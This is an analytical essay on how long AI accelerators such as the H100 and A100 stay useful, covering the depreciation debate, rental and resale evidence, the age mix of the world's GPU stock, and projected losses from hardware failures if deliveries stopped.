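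The rents in the model also fall much faster than most owners' rents did. To earn $36,000 in the second year after all those charges, the chip must rent for at least about $8.50 an hour. SemiAnalysis' index was $4.44 in the third quarter of 2024, and one-year contracts cost about half that. At the other end of the decline, Brightman puts H100 rents below $1 in early 2026, but according to a note, this was only on the open spot market. SemiAnalysis' index was then about $2.80.

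At October 2026's transaction price of $2.74 and 60% use, the chip brings in $14,400 in its fourth year. Subtracting $5,600 for cash costs, which is deliberately high, and $7,500 for depreciation and the required return leaves a profit of about $1,300. The break-even rent is about $2.50, so the chip passes narrowly, without the collapse in the original example.

Brightman also argues that most of the industry's spending replaces obsolete hardware. If the hardware lasts three years, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion that the big cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 would add to their capital. If they spent about $400 billion in 2025, the other $435 billion matches one year's straight-line depreciation on everything they bought from 2024 to 2026.

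That figure measures lost value, not the chips that need replacing. It includes a third of the cost of equipment bought in 2026, which is still new. Equipment that reaches the end of a three-year life in 2026 would have been bought in 2023, when the companies spent only $175 billion, including on buildings. So even if every chip left service at exactly three years, roughly three quarters of the 2026 spending would go towards expansion.

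### What the companies and their defenders reply

NVIDIA replied to Burry within weeks that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years, based on how long the chips last and how much use they get, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Burry disputes those schedules, so citing them proves little by itself. The customers' records of use would be real evidence, but NVIDIA didn't publish any. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also undermined the point in March 2025 by joking that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (the H100 is a Hopper chip). A year later, Hopper rental prices were rising, contrary to both Huang's joke and Burry's forecast.

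Tully reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the useful life of the company's chips, servers and networking gear at five to six years in his 2026 letter to shareholders. This figure restates the accounting estimate without adding evidence for it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. Software can raise an old chip's output, but the chip's income depends on what customers will pay for that output. If better software doubles the work every A100 can do, customers need half as many A100s for the same work. Rents then fall unless demand grows enough to use the extra capacity, as it did in 2026.

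In SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), theCUBE Research describes where that demand might come from. In its outline, a chip trains the largest models in its first two years, answers users' requests in years three and four, and does less urgent work, such as overnight data analysis, in years five and six. The firm expects the big cloud companies to settle on five-year lives as new chips arrive faster. The outline is plausible, but its stages are not measurements of real chips, and many of the companies the article discusses sponsor the firm.

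Cooper isn't persuaded that five or six years is unreasonable, but he agrees with Burry that early depreciation on AI equipment may well be too low. He blames the accounting rules that govern asset grouping and changes in estimates, not the managers.

National Law Review likewise rejects the word "fraud", because a longer useful life is a revised estimate. The word might apply if a company's managers knew they would retire the equipment sooner, but Burry hasn't published evidence of that.

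### The right life with the wrong pattern

Zeoli, who writes the newsletter *Data Gravity*, thinks the dispute should be about how to spread a GPU's cost over its life. He accepts that six years may be a fair life, but thinks it is wrong to charge the same amount every year because a GPU brings in most of its revenue early.

His example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage. It is rented out 70% of the time at spot prices, with cash operating costs of 40 cents an hour. After those costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year and about $12,000 a year in years four to six, assuming rents stay at $2.35 an hour in those years. Half of the roughly $101,000 total comes in the first two years.

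He proposes an old textbook method called sum-of-years-digits. For a six-year life, add the numbers from one to six to get 21. The owner charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. On $40,000 the first charge is

$40,000 × 6/21 ≈ $11,400,

and the last is about $1,900. The table sets both methods against the cash the chip earns.

| Year | Net cash | Straight-line charge | Share of cash | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Share of cash |
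|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | 21% | $11,429 | 35% |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | 37% | $9,524 | 54% |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | 45% | $7,619 | 52% |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | 56% | $5,714 | 48% |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | 56% | $3,810 | 32% |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | 56% | $1,905 | 16% |

With equal annual charges, reported profit on the chip falls from about $25,800 in the first year to $5,300 in the sixth. The total charge is $40,000 under either method.

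Zeoli claims that sum-of-years-digits depreciation stays within a few points of the cash throughout. That is roughly right if each year's charge and cash are measured as shares of their six-year totals, since the largest gap is then seven points. But the charge ranges from 16% to 54% of the year's cash. It is too high in the second and third years and too low in the last two. Straight-line depreciation fits the cash better in years two, three and six, and its one large error is in the first year, when the shortage made spot rents exceptionally high. An owner with one-year contracts, like the one in the earlier H100 example, would have earned more in the fourth year than in the second.

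So the case for charging more depreciation in the early years is sound, but the right pattern depends on how rents fall, and we can't determine that from one cohort bought during a shortage. According to National Law Review, straight-line depreciation is only a convention under US rules, and companies may use an accelerated method if it better reflects how they use up an asset's value.

Car rental companies already adjust depreciation to the used-car market. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023, when the resale value of electric cars fell. Lenders are cautious about GPUs too, and typically require borrowers to repay GPU-backed loans over three to five years, within the term of the borrower's contract with its customer. Zeoli takes this as a sign that lenders depreciate chips in line with the income they bring in. But lenders may only want their money back before the contract ends,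 which is sensible however long the chips last.

### Why fast growth flatters margins

In a fleet of constant size, depreciation is a larger share of earnings for old chips and a smaller share for new ones, and the two balance out. If every chip follows the example above, straight-line depreciation equals $40,000 for every $101,000 of cash the fleet earns, or about 40%.

A growing fleet has more new chips than old ones. If purchases grow by 50% a year, then for every 100 chips in their first year there are 67 in their second, 44 in their third and only 13 in their sixth. About 61% of the fleet is in its first two years, compared with 33% in a fleet of constant size. New chips earn more, so they bring in most of the fleet's cash, and depreciation is only 31% of that cash, or 29% if purchases grow by 75% a year.

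If purchases then level off, depreciation gradually climbs back to 40% of cash and the profit margin falls by about ten points, even with no chip failures or changes in accounting estimates. With sum-of-years-digits depreciation, the share stays at 40% to 41% at every growth rate. Growth of this kind is realistic, since the four largest buyers spent about $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, and plan to spend $670 billion in 2026.

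But the ten points depend on that exceptional first year. If the chip had earned no more in its first year than in its second, growth of 50% would lower the share only from 46% to 42%. If a chip earned the same every year, growth would not affect the margin.

Unfinished buildings delay the expense further, because companies don't start to depreciate equipment until it enters service. In December 2025, National Law Review put the big cloud companies' construction in progress at more than $100 billion. This doesn't inflate the margin on chips already running, but it means depreciation will rise sharply whichever service life the companies use. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Oracle's depreciation charge could grow from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion by 2029, or 28% of its expected revenue, according to *Mind The GAAP Again*. That forecast assumes GPU lives of up to six years, so the charge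 could grow this much even if Burry's three-year estimate is too short.

### Three questions, and where the sides really disagree

Rajgopal separates three questions that people usually mix together in this debate: whether companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, how much they must spend to maintain their current operations, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Whether a company depreciates a chip correctly does not determine whether the chip is a good investment.

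| | Is the cost spread too slowly? | What does it take to stand still? | Does the investment pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burry | Yes, real lives are two to three years | – | Use alone doesn't prove it |
| NVIDIA and Nadella | No, chips stay useful for longer | – | – |
| Cooper | Possibly, because of grouping rather than unrealistic lives | – | – |
| Zeoli | Yes in the early years, even if six years is right | – | It did for an H100 bought in 2023 |
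| Brightman | Yes, the economic life is closer to three years | About two thirds of 2026 spending | Doubtful for the industry |

Burry and NVIDIA directly disagree about how long chips remain useful. Zeoli can accept NVIDIA's six years and still agree with Burry that current profits are too high. Brightman's main worry is whether competition will leave any profit for the companies that buy chips, so he and Nadella can both be right that old chips keep working. In Brightman's own example, though, the H100 earns more than its purchase price in the second year alone, so it is poor evidence for that worry.

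The sides also value chips differently. Luria uses the price a buyer would pay, Nadella considers what a chip can do for its current owner, and Brightman compares the chip with newer hardware that could do the same work for less. Rajgopal points out that these values can differ widely for the same chip. Specialized equipment, such as the chips Meta uses to choose which advertisements to show, may have few buyers but still be worth a lot to its owner.

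Standing still can also mean either keeping the same computing power or keeping up with competitors. Replacing the same computing power can cost less than the old equipment did, because chips improve, but keeping up with competitors that are doubling their capacity can cost far more than depreciation, even if none of the old chips needs replacing.

### Testing three and six

Physical failure rates give little support to a three-year life. At Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 97% of GPUs would still work after six years. That projection assumes the rate stays level, and Titan's fourth year suggests it may not. But Burry's argument requires most chips to be worthless by year three, and no public data on recent accelerators show failures close to that level.

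The rental evidence is strongest for the A100, which Zeoli calls "the completed experiment". Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and six years later they rent for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Part of that fall probably comes from comparing Amazon's list price with cheaper clouds' prices. But an A100 still earns about three times its cash cost, years after Burry's schedule would have written it off. H100s bought in mid-2023 are also more than three years old, and at $2.74 an hour they earn more than four times a high estimate of their cash costs. Burry's comparison with barely profitable planes doesn't fit either chip at 2026 prices.

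Resale prices fit six equal annual charges less well. According to a press report that National Law Review cites, H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. After three years, a six-year straight-line schedule leaves half the cost on the books, sum-of-years-digits leaves 29% and a three-year schedule leaves nothing. Luria's forecast of a loss of 85% to 90% within three to four years would be close to sum-of-years-digits, which leaves 14% after four. A chip that still sells for a third of its original price isn't worthless, so these prices fit a long life with a steep early loss better than a three-year life.

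The retirement record supports the same conclusion. Cloud providers offered old GPU models for seven to nine years, although many individual chips were younger than that when they were retired. In late 2024 Amazon retired some equipment early, which would be a counterexample if that equipment included accelerators.

Burry's side still has the argument from scarcity. Every rent since late 2025 that supports a longer life comes from a market short of chips, so those rents can't show what an old H100 would earn in a glut. The unsold servers that The Information reported in November 2026 may be the first real test. If H100 rents fell below about 64 cents an hour and stayed there, owners would switch off working chips after four or five years, and six would be too long. If rents stayed well above that through a year or more of plentiful supply, the scarcity argument would fail.

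A count of retirements would settle the matter more directly. For H100s bought in 2023, it would need to show how many were still earning revenue at the end of each year until 2029, and whether the rest had broken, been replaced by newer chips or gone to another owner. If most had been retired by the end of 2027 because they were no longer wanted, though they still worked, the right life would be closer to three or four years. If most were still earning more than their running costs in 2029, six years would have been a fair estimate. Recording the cash earned at each age would also test Zeoli's claim, preferably for chips bought in several different years, so that one shortage didn't determine the result. Parker wants companies to disclose at least the life they assume for each type of equipment and the date of their latest study. That would be a start, but an assumed life doesn't show when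 chips are actually retired.

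## How old are the accelerators now in use?

Most of the world's AI computing power is less than about a year old. Too few accelerators are old enough to settle the dispute over whether they last three years or six, and any forecast of losses depends on when the rest will reach that age.

The chance of failure can rise steeply with age. In the imaginary fleet with a Weibull shape of 4 and a time scale of eight years, a new accelerator has about a one in 4,000 chance of failing in the next 12 months, while a five-year-old one has a 15% chance. A stock of mostly new accelerators should therefore have few wear-out failures for several years.

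But accelerators bought together also age together. A company that buys 1,000 a year has a mix of ages and loses a few of the oldest each year. If it instead buys 6,000 in one year, it loses almost none at first and then most of them within a few years. Thousands of Titan's GPUs failed together in this way because of a defect.

### Chips sold since 2022

No public register lists the accelerators in service, so the best substitute is manufacturers' sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates quarterly sales of each chip model, mainly from companies' revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. Google's TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100s, an A100 as about 0.3 and the small TPU v5e as 0.2.

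The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The figures for 2026 are projections. The shares are for the end of 2026 and assume that every chip sold is still in use.

| Year of sale | Age at end of 2026 | Computing power (million H100-equivalents) | Share | Chips (million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (projected) | under 1 year | 27–34 | 57–63% | 11–17 | 34–45% |
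| 2025 | 1–2 years | 13.7 | 25–29% | 9.5 | 25–30% |
| 2024 | 2–3 years | 5.2 | 9–11% | 8.3 | 22–26% |
| 2022–2023 | over 3 years | 1.6 | about 3% | 3.2 | 8–10% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 include a correction from March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new disclosures from Amazon cut the estimate for its Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. The correction hardly affects the ages, because it lowers the counts for both years.

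The quarterly estimates stop partway through the last quarter of 2025. For the whole quarter, the company totals in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's spending and price figures imply that this was about 2.5 million chips.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applying that growth rate to the 2025 total gives an upper estimate of 34 million H100-equivalents for 2026.

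The lower estimate, 27 million, assumes that sales only doubled. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026), on which it is based, found that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the 12.3 million H100-equivalents sold by June 2025 would have grown to about 32 million a year later. Some 20.5 million of these had been sold by the end of 2025, which leaves 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, about twice as many as in the first half of 2025.

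The true figure could be nearer the top of the range if TPU sales stay as high as they were around mid-2026. Venkat Somala and Josh You report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, from early May to early August. Those chips amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. Google's total in the last quarter of 2025 was just under one million H100-equivalents.

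The number of chips sold in 2026 is less certain. The TPUs in that shipment averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, about the same as NVIDIA's newest Blackwell chips. The average for all chips sold was 1.8 in late 2025 and rising. The table's 2026 figure is based on an assumed average of 2 to 2.5.

### Why the chips are older than the computing power

At the end of 2026, about a third of all chips are more than two years old, but they provide only about an eighth of the computing power. The average age is about a year and a half if every chip counts equally, and about one year if chips are weighted by computing power.

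The difference arises because chips have improved faster than their numbers have grown. NVIDIA sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier (1.03 million against 1.07 million), but they had almost three times the computing power. Because the number of chips sold had stopped growing, each new quarter's sales did little to lower the average age per chip.

The gap between chip count and computing power is even wider for TPUs. By September 2025, half of the TPUs in Epoch AI's data were under a year old, and that half supplied 77% of TPU computing power. Google had moved from the v5e to the v6e, which has almost five times the computing power per chip. TPUs were 29% of all chips sold and 18% of the computing power, while NVIDIA's GPUs were half of the chips and two thirds of the computing power.

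Whether to count chips or computing power depends on the question. A repair shop needs to know how many chips will reach their fifth year, because a broken A100 takes about as much work to replace as a broken B200. Anyone estimating how much AI the world could still run needs to count computing power, and peak 8-bit speed is only one measure of that. Li found that capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing power grew 2.6-fold. That growth implies that 78% (1 − 1/4.6) of the capacity to run agents was less than a year old.

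### The age of a steadily growing stock

That calculation needs only the growth of the stock over one year. With steady growth, a similar formula gives the share below any age. Suppose sales grow at a continuous rate g, so that sales s years ago were Ae^(−gs) per year, where A is the current rate. If nobody retires any chips, the total stock is

∫₀^∞ Ae^(−gs) ds = A/g.

The part sold in the last a years is

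∫₀^a Ae^(−gs) ds = (A/g)(1 − e^(−ga)).

Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the stock aged up to a years:

1 − e^(−ga).

If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.92. By the formula, 60% of the stock is then under one year old, 84% under two and 94% under three. The average age is 1/g, or 1.1 years. Half of the stock is less than about nine months old, which is the time sales take to double.

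The next table compares the formula with the sales data, all in computing power.

| Age | Formula, 2.5-fold growth | Sales data, end of September 2025 | Projection, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 60% | 70% | 57–63% |
| 1–2 years | 24% | 24% | 25–29% |
| 2–3 years | 10% | 5% | 9–11% |
| Over 3 years | 6% | 1% | about 3% |

The formula fits the projection well up to an age of three years. It overstates the share of older chips because it is based on sales growing 2.5-fold every year. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so sales before 2023 were much smaller than the formula implies.

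The same surge explains why the stock was younger in September 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth at 3.3-fold a year, based on sales between 2022 and late 2025. At that rate, the formula gives 70% of accelerators under one year old and 91% under two, close to the data for September 2025. Growth has since slowed, so the stock has aged a little.

With 2.5-fold growth, the formula predicts that 16% of chips, by number, will be more than two years old at the end of 2026. The true share is probably twice that.

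### Missing old chips and uninstalled new ones

The sales data make the stock of accelerators look younger than it is because they leave out the oldest ones. The data start in 2022 for NVIDIA, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so they omit Google's eight-year-old TPUs and the first two years of A100s.

Epoch AI expects the gap for Amazon, AMD and Huawei to matter little, because it puts their share of chip production at less than 10% in early 2024. But in its quarterly table, even after the Trainium2 correction, these companies account for 27% of the chips and 19% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. If they had the same shares in 2022 and 2023, chips over three years old would make up about 11% to 13% of all chips at the end of 2026, instead of 8% to 10%. These older chips would still provide about 4% of the total computing power.

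On the other hand, Epoch AI doesn't subtract broken or scrapped chips. Most of these are probably old, so counting them probably makes the chips in use look older than they are. But even if owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the computing power in the first table would fall by only about 3%, and the number of chips by up to 10%.

New chips are a larger source of error, because a sold chip may not be running yet. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready for installation, but these can sit uninstalled until a building, power or network equipment is available. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also allows for a delay between NVIDIA recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips.

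With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay between sale and first use means that 20% of all the computing power ever sold isn't in service yet. With a six-month delay, the share is 37%. If age is counted from the day a chip starts work, a constant delay doesn't change the mix of ages, because the chips in service are all those sold up to three or six months ago, and that smaller stock has the same mix as everything sold to date. If delays are getting longer, fewer new chips are starting work than with a constant delay, and the installed stock is older than the table suggests.

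The estimates are also uncertain, with most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges extending by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate, though the figures for NVIDIA are more precise. Errors in the latest year's sales distort each year's share of the total, and 2026 is both the largest cohort and the least certain. Errors that affect every year by the same proportion cancel out.

### Meta's fleet

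A single company's accelerators can be much older or younger than the world average, depending on how many it bought recently. If a company doubled its fleet in the past year without retiring any chips, half of its fleet is less than a year old.

In November 2026 Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and listed his assumptions in a public spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has said more about its chip counts than its rivals have. It also doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

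Reconstructing a company's fleet from public announcements can check the worldwide figures in a way that sales data can't, because it follows one buyer's chips instead of one maker's. Epoch AI's sales data also omit the accelerators that Meta designs for itself. But announcements usually cover the chips a company buys, not those it removes, so the reconstruction requires an assumption about how long old chips stay in service. A longer assumed life makes the fleet look older, so the resulting ages are weak evidence of how long the chips last.

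### A stock of similar age and design

At the end of 2026, chips sold in 2025 and 2026 account for 86% to 88% of the computing power. They will all turn four in 2029 or 2030. If a defect appeared at the same age as Titan's, most of the affected chips would reach that age within about two years of each other.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation made up about 42% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025, but only 16% of the chips. Because these chips share a design, one bad component on Blackwell boards could threaten a large part of the world's computing power.

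New generations have quickly replaced older ones as the main source of computing power. In an older analysis of NVIDIA's chips, Epoch AI found that each earlier generation usually fell below half of the total computing power about four years after its launch. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, fell below half of NVIDIA's total in the third quarter of 2025, three years after its first sales. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, has begun shipping, but NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of it by the end of July 2026.

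The stock of accelerators stays young only while sales keep growing. If sales stayed at their 2026 level in 2027, the share of computing power under a year old would fall from about 60% to between 36% and 38% by the end of that year. If sales stopped completely, no computing power would be under a year old by then, and the average age would rise from about one year to two.

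## How fast would the stock shrink if no new accelerators arrived?

If deliveries of accelerators stopped, most of the world's AI computing power would probably still work three years later. After five years, the share still working could be anywhere from about 95% to less than half, because nobody has published how often today's accelerators fail after their fourth year. The estimates below count from the moment deliveries stop (the cutoff). They assume that nobody repairs permanent failures, although repairs and spare parts could slow the loss.

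### Adding up the cohorts

Accelerators of different ages have different chances of surviving another year, so each cohort needs its own calculation. For cohort number i, let Cᵢ be the computing power that still works at the cutoff, in H100-equivalents, and let aᵢ be the cohort's age at that moment, in years. S(a) is the survival curve, the share of accelerators that still work at age a. The share of the original computing power left t years after the cutoff, R(t), is then

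R(t) = [C₁ × S(a₁ + t)/S(a₁) + C₂ × S(a₂ + t)/S(a₂) + …] ÷ [C₁ + C₂ + …].

Each fraction is the chance that an accelerator of the cohort's present age lasts another t years. Dividing by S(aᵢ) is necessary because Cᵢ already excludes accelerators that failed before the cutoff. If 98 of every 100 accelerators reach 2.5 years and 51 reach 5.5 years, then 51 ÷ 98, or 52%, of those now aged 2.5 years will still work in three years.

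If no new accelerators arrived after 2026, the stock would consist of four cohorts totaling 51 million H100-equivalents, based on sales estimates and the middle of the projected range for 2026. This total includes every accelerator sold, even any that have failed, which makes little difference because the stock is so young.

It also treats every accelerator sold as installed, but many would still be in warehouses or unfinished data centres at the cutoff, so the computing power in service would rise at first. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year and a three-month delay between sale and first use, installing the backlog would add about 26%. With a six-month delay, it would add 58%. At all but the highest of the constant loss rates below, losses would take several years to cancel out either increase.

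### A constant share lost each year

The simplest survival curve assumes that owners lose the same share r of their accelerators every year. Every fraction in the formula then equals (1 − r)^t, whatever the cohort's age, so the age of the stock no longer matters:

R(t) = (1 − r)^t.

At 3% a year, for example, 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 91% is left after three years.

| Lost each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
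|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |

The best support for 1% comes from Cui and colleagues' count at Delta, where the replacement rate was 0.45% a year. The 1% figure is cautious because it allows for some faults that Delta's staff missed and for fleets that work their GPUs harder. At this rate, the world would lose 2.5 million H100-equivalents in five years, about as many as buyers acquired in an average month of 2026.

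Three pieces of evidence suggest a replacement rate close to 3% a year, though they are weaker than a published rate, and no operator has published that figure. Meta's 32,000-GPU job would have lost 3.2% of its GPUs a year if every GPU or memory interruption had destroyed one. Goedecke's anonymous commenter reported failures of less than 20% in six years, or at most 3.7% a year. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers over 100,000 GPU-years, during which the older GPUs had 4,220 failures, or about 4% a year on average. An annual loss of 3% is therefore a reasonable pessimistic case for heavily used accelerators, as long as the rate doesn't rise with age.

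The 9% rate comes from counting every interruption from a faulty GPU or its memory in Meta's Llama 3 run as a lost chip, so it is almost certainly too high for accelerators in their first years. Epoch AI's count for the same 54 days is higher, at 268 GPU-related failures, because it includes some smaller categories of GPU fault. That gives a rate of 11% a year, which would leave 56% of the stock after five years.

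Assuming a constant rate becomes less reliable the longer the projection runs, because the whole stock ages. Five years after the cutoff, every accelerator would be at least five years old. The data behind the 1% case cover GPUs that were at most about two and a half years into their recorded service. Summit's steady error counts support a constant rate up to an age of about four, but no public evidence supports one for the sixth or seventh year.

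### If accelerators wore out like Titan's

Titan's older GPUs show how the stock would shrink if the failure rate rose with age. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces their failures to corrosion of one resistor on the board, so they are a special case. But no other large fleet of GPUs has a published survival curve that covers its later years.

The survival curve used here comes from the coefficients that Min and colleagues fitted to 19,319 GPUs. Like the earlier table of Titan's cages, it combines lost connections with memory errors. It covers the whole machine by assuming an average slot and cabinet and averaging survival equally across the 12 combinations of cage and node. By this curve, 95% of GPUs survive three years, 80% four, 60% five and 43% six.

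The next table applies the curve to the four cohorts, using the middle of each cohort's age range. For the accelerators from 2022 and 2023, it uses an age of three and a half years because most of them date from 2023.

| Year of sale | Age at cutoff | Working at cutoff (million H100-equivalents) | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 | 30.5 | 27.2 | 15.7 |
| 2025 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
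| 2024 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2022–2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 51.0 | 40.2 | 22.2 |
| Share left | | 100% | 79% | 44% |

An idealized stock that has always grown 2.5-fold a year gives almost the same result, with 98% left after one year, 92% after two, 79% after three, 62% after four, 45% after five and 31% after six. The annual loss rises from 2% of the remaining stock in the first year to 22% in the fourth. If the first year's loss rate continued, about 89% would be left after five years, twice the 45% given here.

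Titan's average loss of about 4% a year would be just as misleading. Applied as a constant rate, it would leave 82% of accelerators after five years. The average is low because Oak Ridge replaced thousands of GPUs before they could fail, and the replacements rarely failed. After a cutoff, owners would have no new boards to install.

Cooling changes the result more than anything else in this case. If every accelerator aged like the GPUs in Titan's bottom cage, where the air was coolest, 78% of the computing power would be left after five years, compared with 16% if they all aged like those in the top cage. The number of chips would fall faster than computing power, because the older cohorts contain many small chips. About 71% of chips would still work after three years and 38% after five.

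The fit may overstate losses because it counts a GPU as lost at its first double-bit memory error, although a healthy GPU can have an occasional one and keep working. It may also understate them because it covers only two of the ways a GPU can fail. The curve is extrapolated beyond an age of about seven years, because Titan shut down at that point. This affects the five-year figure only slightly, since the accelerators that would be older than seven by then provide about an eighth of the initial computing power.

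A defect like Titan's would probably affect one design or one supplier's parts and leave other accelerators alone. If two fifths of the stock had such a defect, with the same mix of ages as the rest, and all other accelerators failed at 1% a year, the share left would be

0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 95% ≈ 75%

after five years. This is well below the 95% of the 1% case but far above the 45% that would remain if every accelerator had the defect.

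### Scrapping at a fixed age

Many estimates instead assume that an accelerator works until a set age and then leaves service. Let L be that age in years. An accelerator is still in service t years after the cutoff only if it was younger than L − t at the cutoff. In a stock whose sales have grown at a continuous rate g, the share left is therefore

R(t) = (1 − e^(−g(L − t))) ÷ (1 − e^(−gL)).

The denominator is there because owners have already scrapped everything older than L. For growth of 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI found for sales since 2024, e^(−g) is 1/2.5, or 0.4. With scrapping at three years, the share left after two years is

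(1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4³) = 0.6 ÷ 0.936 ≈ 64%.

| Years after the cutoff | Scrapped at 3 years | Scrapped at 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 98% |
| 3 | 0 | 94% |
| 4 | 0 | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | 60% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The stock shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, because most of it is new. With a six-year limit, the sixth year removes 60% of the original computing power, nearly all of which companies bought in the 12 months before new supply stopped. Projected sales for 2026 give similar results, with 97% left after three years, 86% to 88% after four and 57% to 63% after five.

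Faster growth before the cutoff makes the stock younger and postpones the losses. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. With a three-year limit, 69% of the stock would be left two years after the cutoff if sales had always tripled each year, instead of 64%, and 57% would be left if they had only doubled. The last accelerator would leave on the same date at any growth rate, since that date depends only on L.

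The stock would shrink faster when measured by the number of chips. With a three-year limit, 71% to 76% of the chips in service at the cutoff would remain after one year, and 38% to 49% after two.

### Why accounting lives are the wrong input

A chip can keep working after its accounting life ends, so the three- and six-year lives common in company accounts may be too short to use as L.

The accounts also reflect companies' decisions to scrap working accelerators, mainly to make room for better ones. After a cutoff there would be no new chips to buy, so scrapping a working H100 would only leave its slot empty.

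The date of Titan's retirement in 2019 mainly reflects when its replacement, Summit, was ready. Goedecke argues that Titan could have kept running, but that Oak Ridge did better to spend its money and maintenance effort on newer hardware. If nobody had been able to build Summit, Titan's retirement date would have been some evidence of how long its GPUs could work.

Owners already keep some accelerators longer than the service lives assumed in their accounts, even though new ones are on sale. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server. AWS has rented out A100s since 2020, so the oldest were more than five years old. When Amazon bought them, it assumed its servers would last only four years. If the claim is true, Amazon's early retirements of equipment in late 2024 didn't include A100 servers. Goedecke treats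 the executive's claim with some caution because AWS might have a stock of unused A100s to swap in for broken ones. A server can also stay in service while staff replace the GPUs inside it, so the claim doesn't rule out GPU failures.

Accounting lives can also change when the hardware doesn't. A forecast that used Amazon's accounting lives as retirement ages would have moved the date of the last working server two years later between 2021 and 2024, although the servers were no more durable. SiliconANGLE adds that cloud companies settled on six years before the wave of spending on AI, then carried that assumption over to AI hardware. The companies' confidence that they could find other work for ageing general-purpose servers justified the longer lives.

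Accounting lives may deserve some weight because they can reflect a company's own failure records. If Amazon's removal records showed that GPUs failed in large numbers in their fifth year, its accounts would eventually reflect that. But outsiders can't separate the effect of failures from everything else in the estimate. When Amazon shortened an accounting life, it cited faster technology development, which would no longer be a reason to scrap hardware if no new accelerators arrived.

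A six-year limit can overstate or understate the remaining stock. Compared with the Titan case, it overstates the stock after three years (94% instead of 79%) and understates it after six (nothing instead of 31%). Compared with a constant 1% loss, it understates the stock throughout the last four years, and after six years it leaves nothing instead of 94%.

If deliveries stopped because demand for AI had collapsed, rents could fall below the cost of electricity and staff, and some owners might switch off working accelerators. Goedecke expects that even in such a slump, companies short of money would run their existing chips for six years or longer because they couldn't afford new ones. Idle chips would remain usable if stored properly, and their owners could restart them when rents recovered, so they still count towards an estimate of how much AI the world could run.

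### Working chips and usable computing power

A surviving accelerator is useful only if the parts around it work too. Eight GPUs share one server, and Epoch AI concludes that most of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips go into racks that connect 72. If one GPU fails and nobody replaces it, a job that needs all eight or all 72 can no longer run on that server or rack, even though the other GPUs still work.

The size of this effect depends on how many missing GPUs a job can tolerate. If each GPU works with probability s and failures are independent, all eight GPUs in a server work with probability s⁸, and all 72 in a rack with probability s⁷². The table also shows a less strict case, in which a rack remains useful as long as at least 64 of its GPUs work, leaving eight as spares.

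| Yearly loss and time since cutoff | GPUs working | Servers with all 8 working | Racks with at least 64 of 72 working | Racks with all 72 working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3 years | 97% | 79% | over 99% | 11% |
| 1%, 5 years | 95% | 67% | 99% | 3% |
| 3%, 3 years | 91% | 48% | 83% | about 0.1% |
| 3%, 5 years | 86% | 30% | 30% | under 0.1% |

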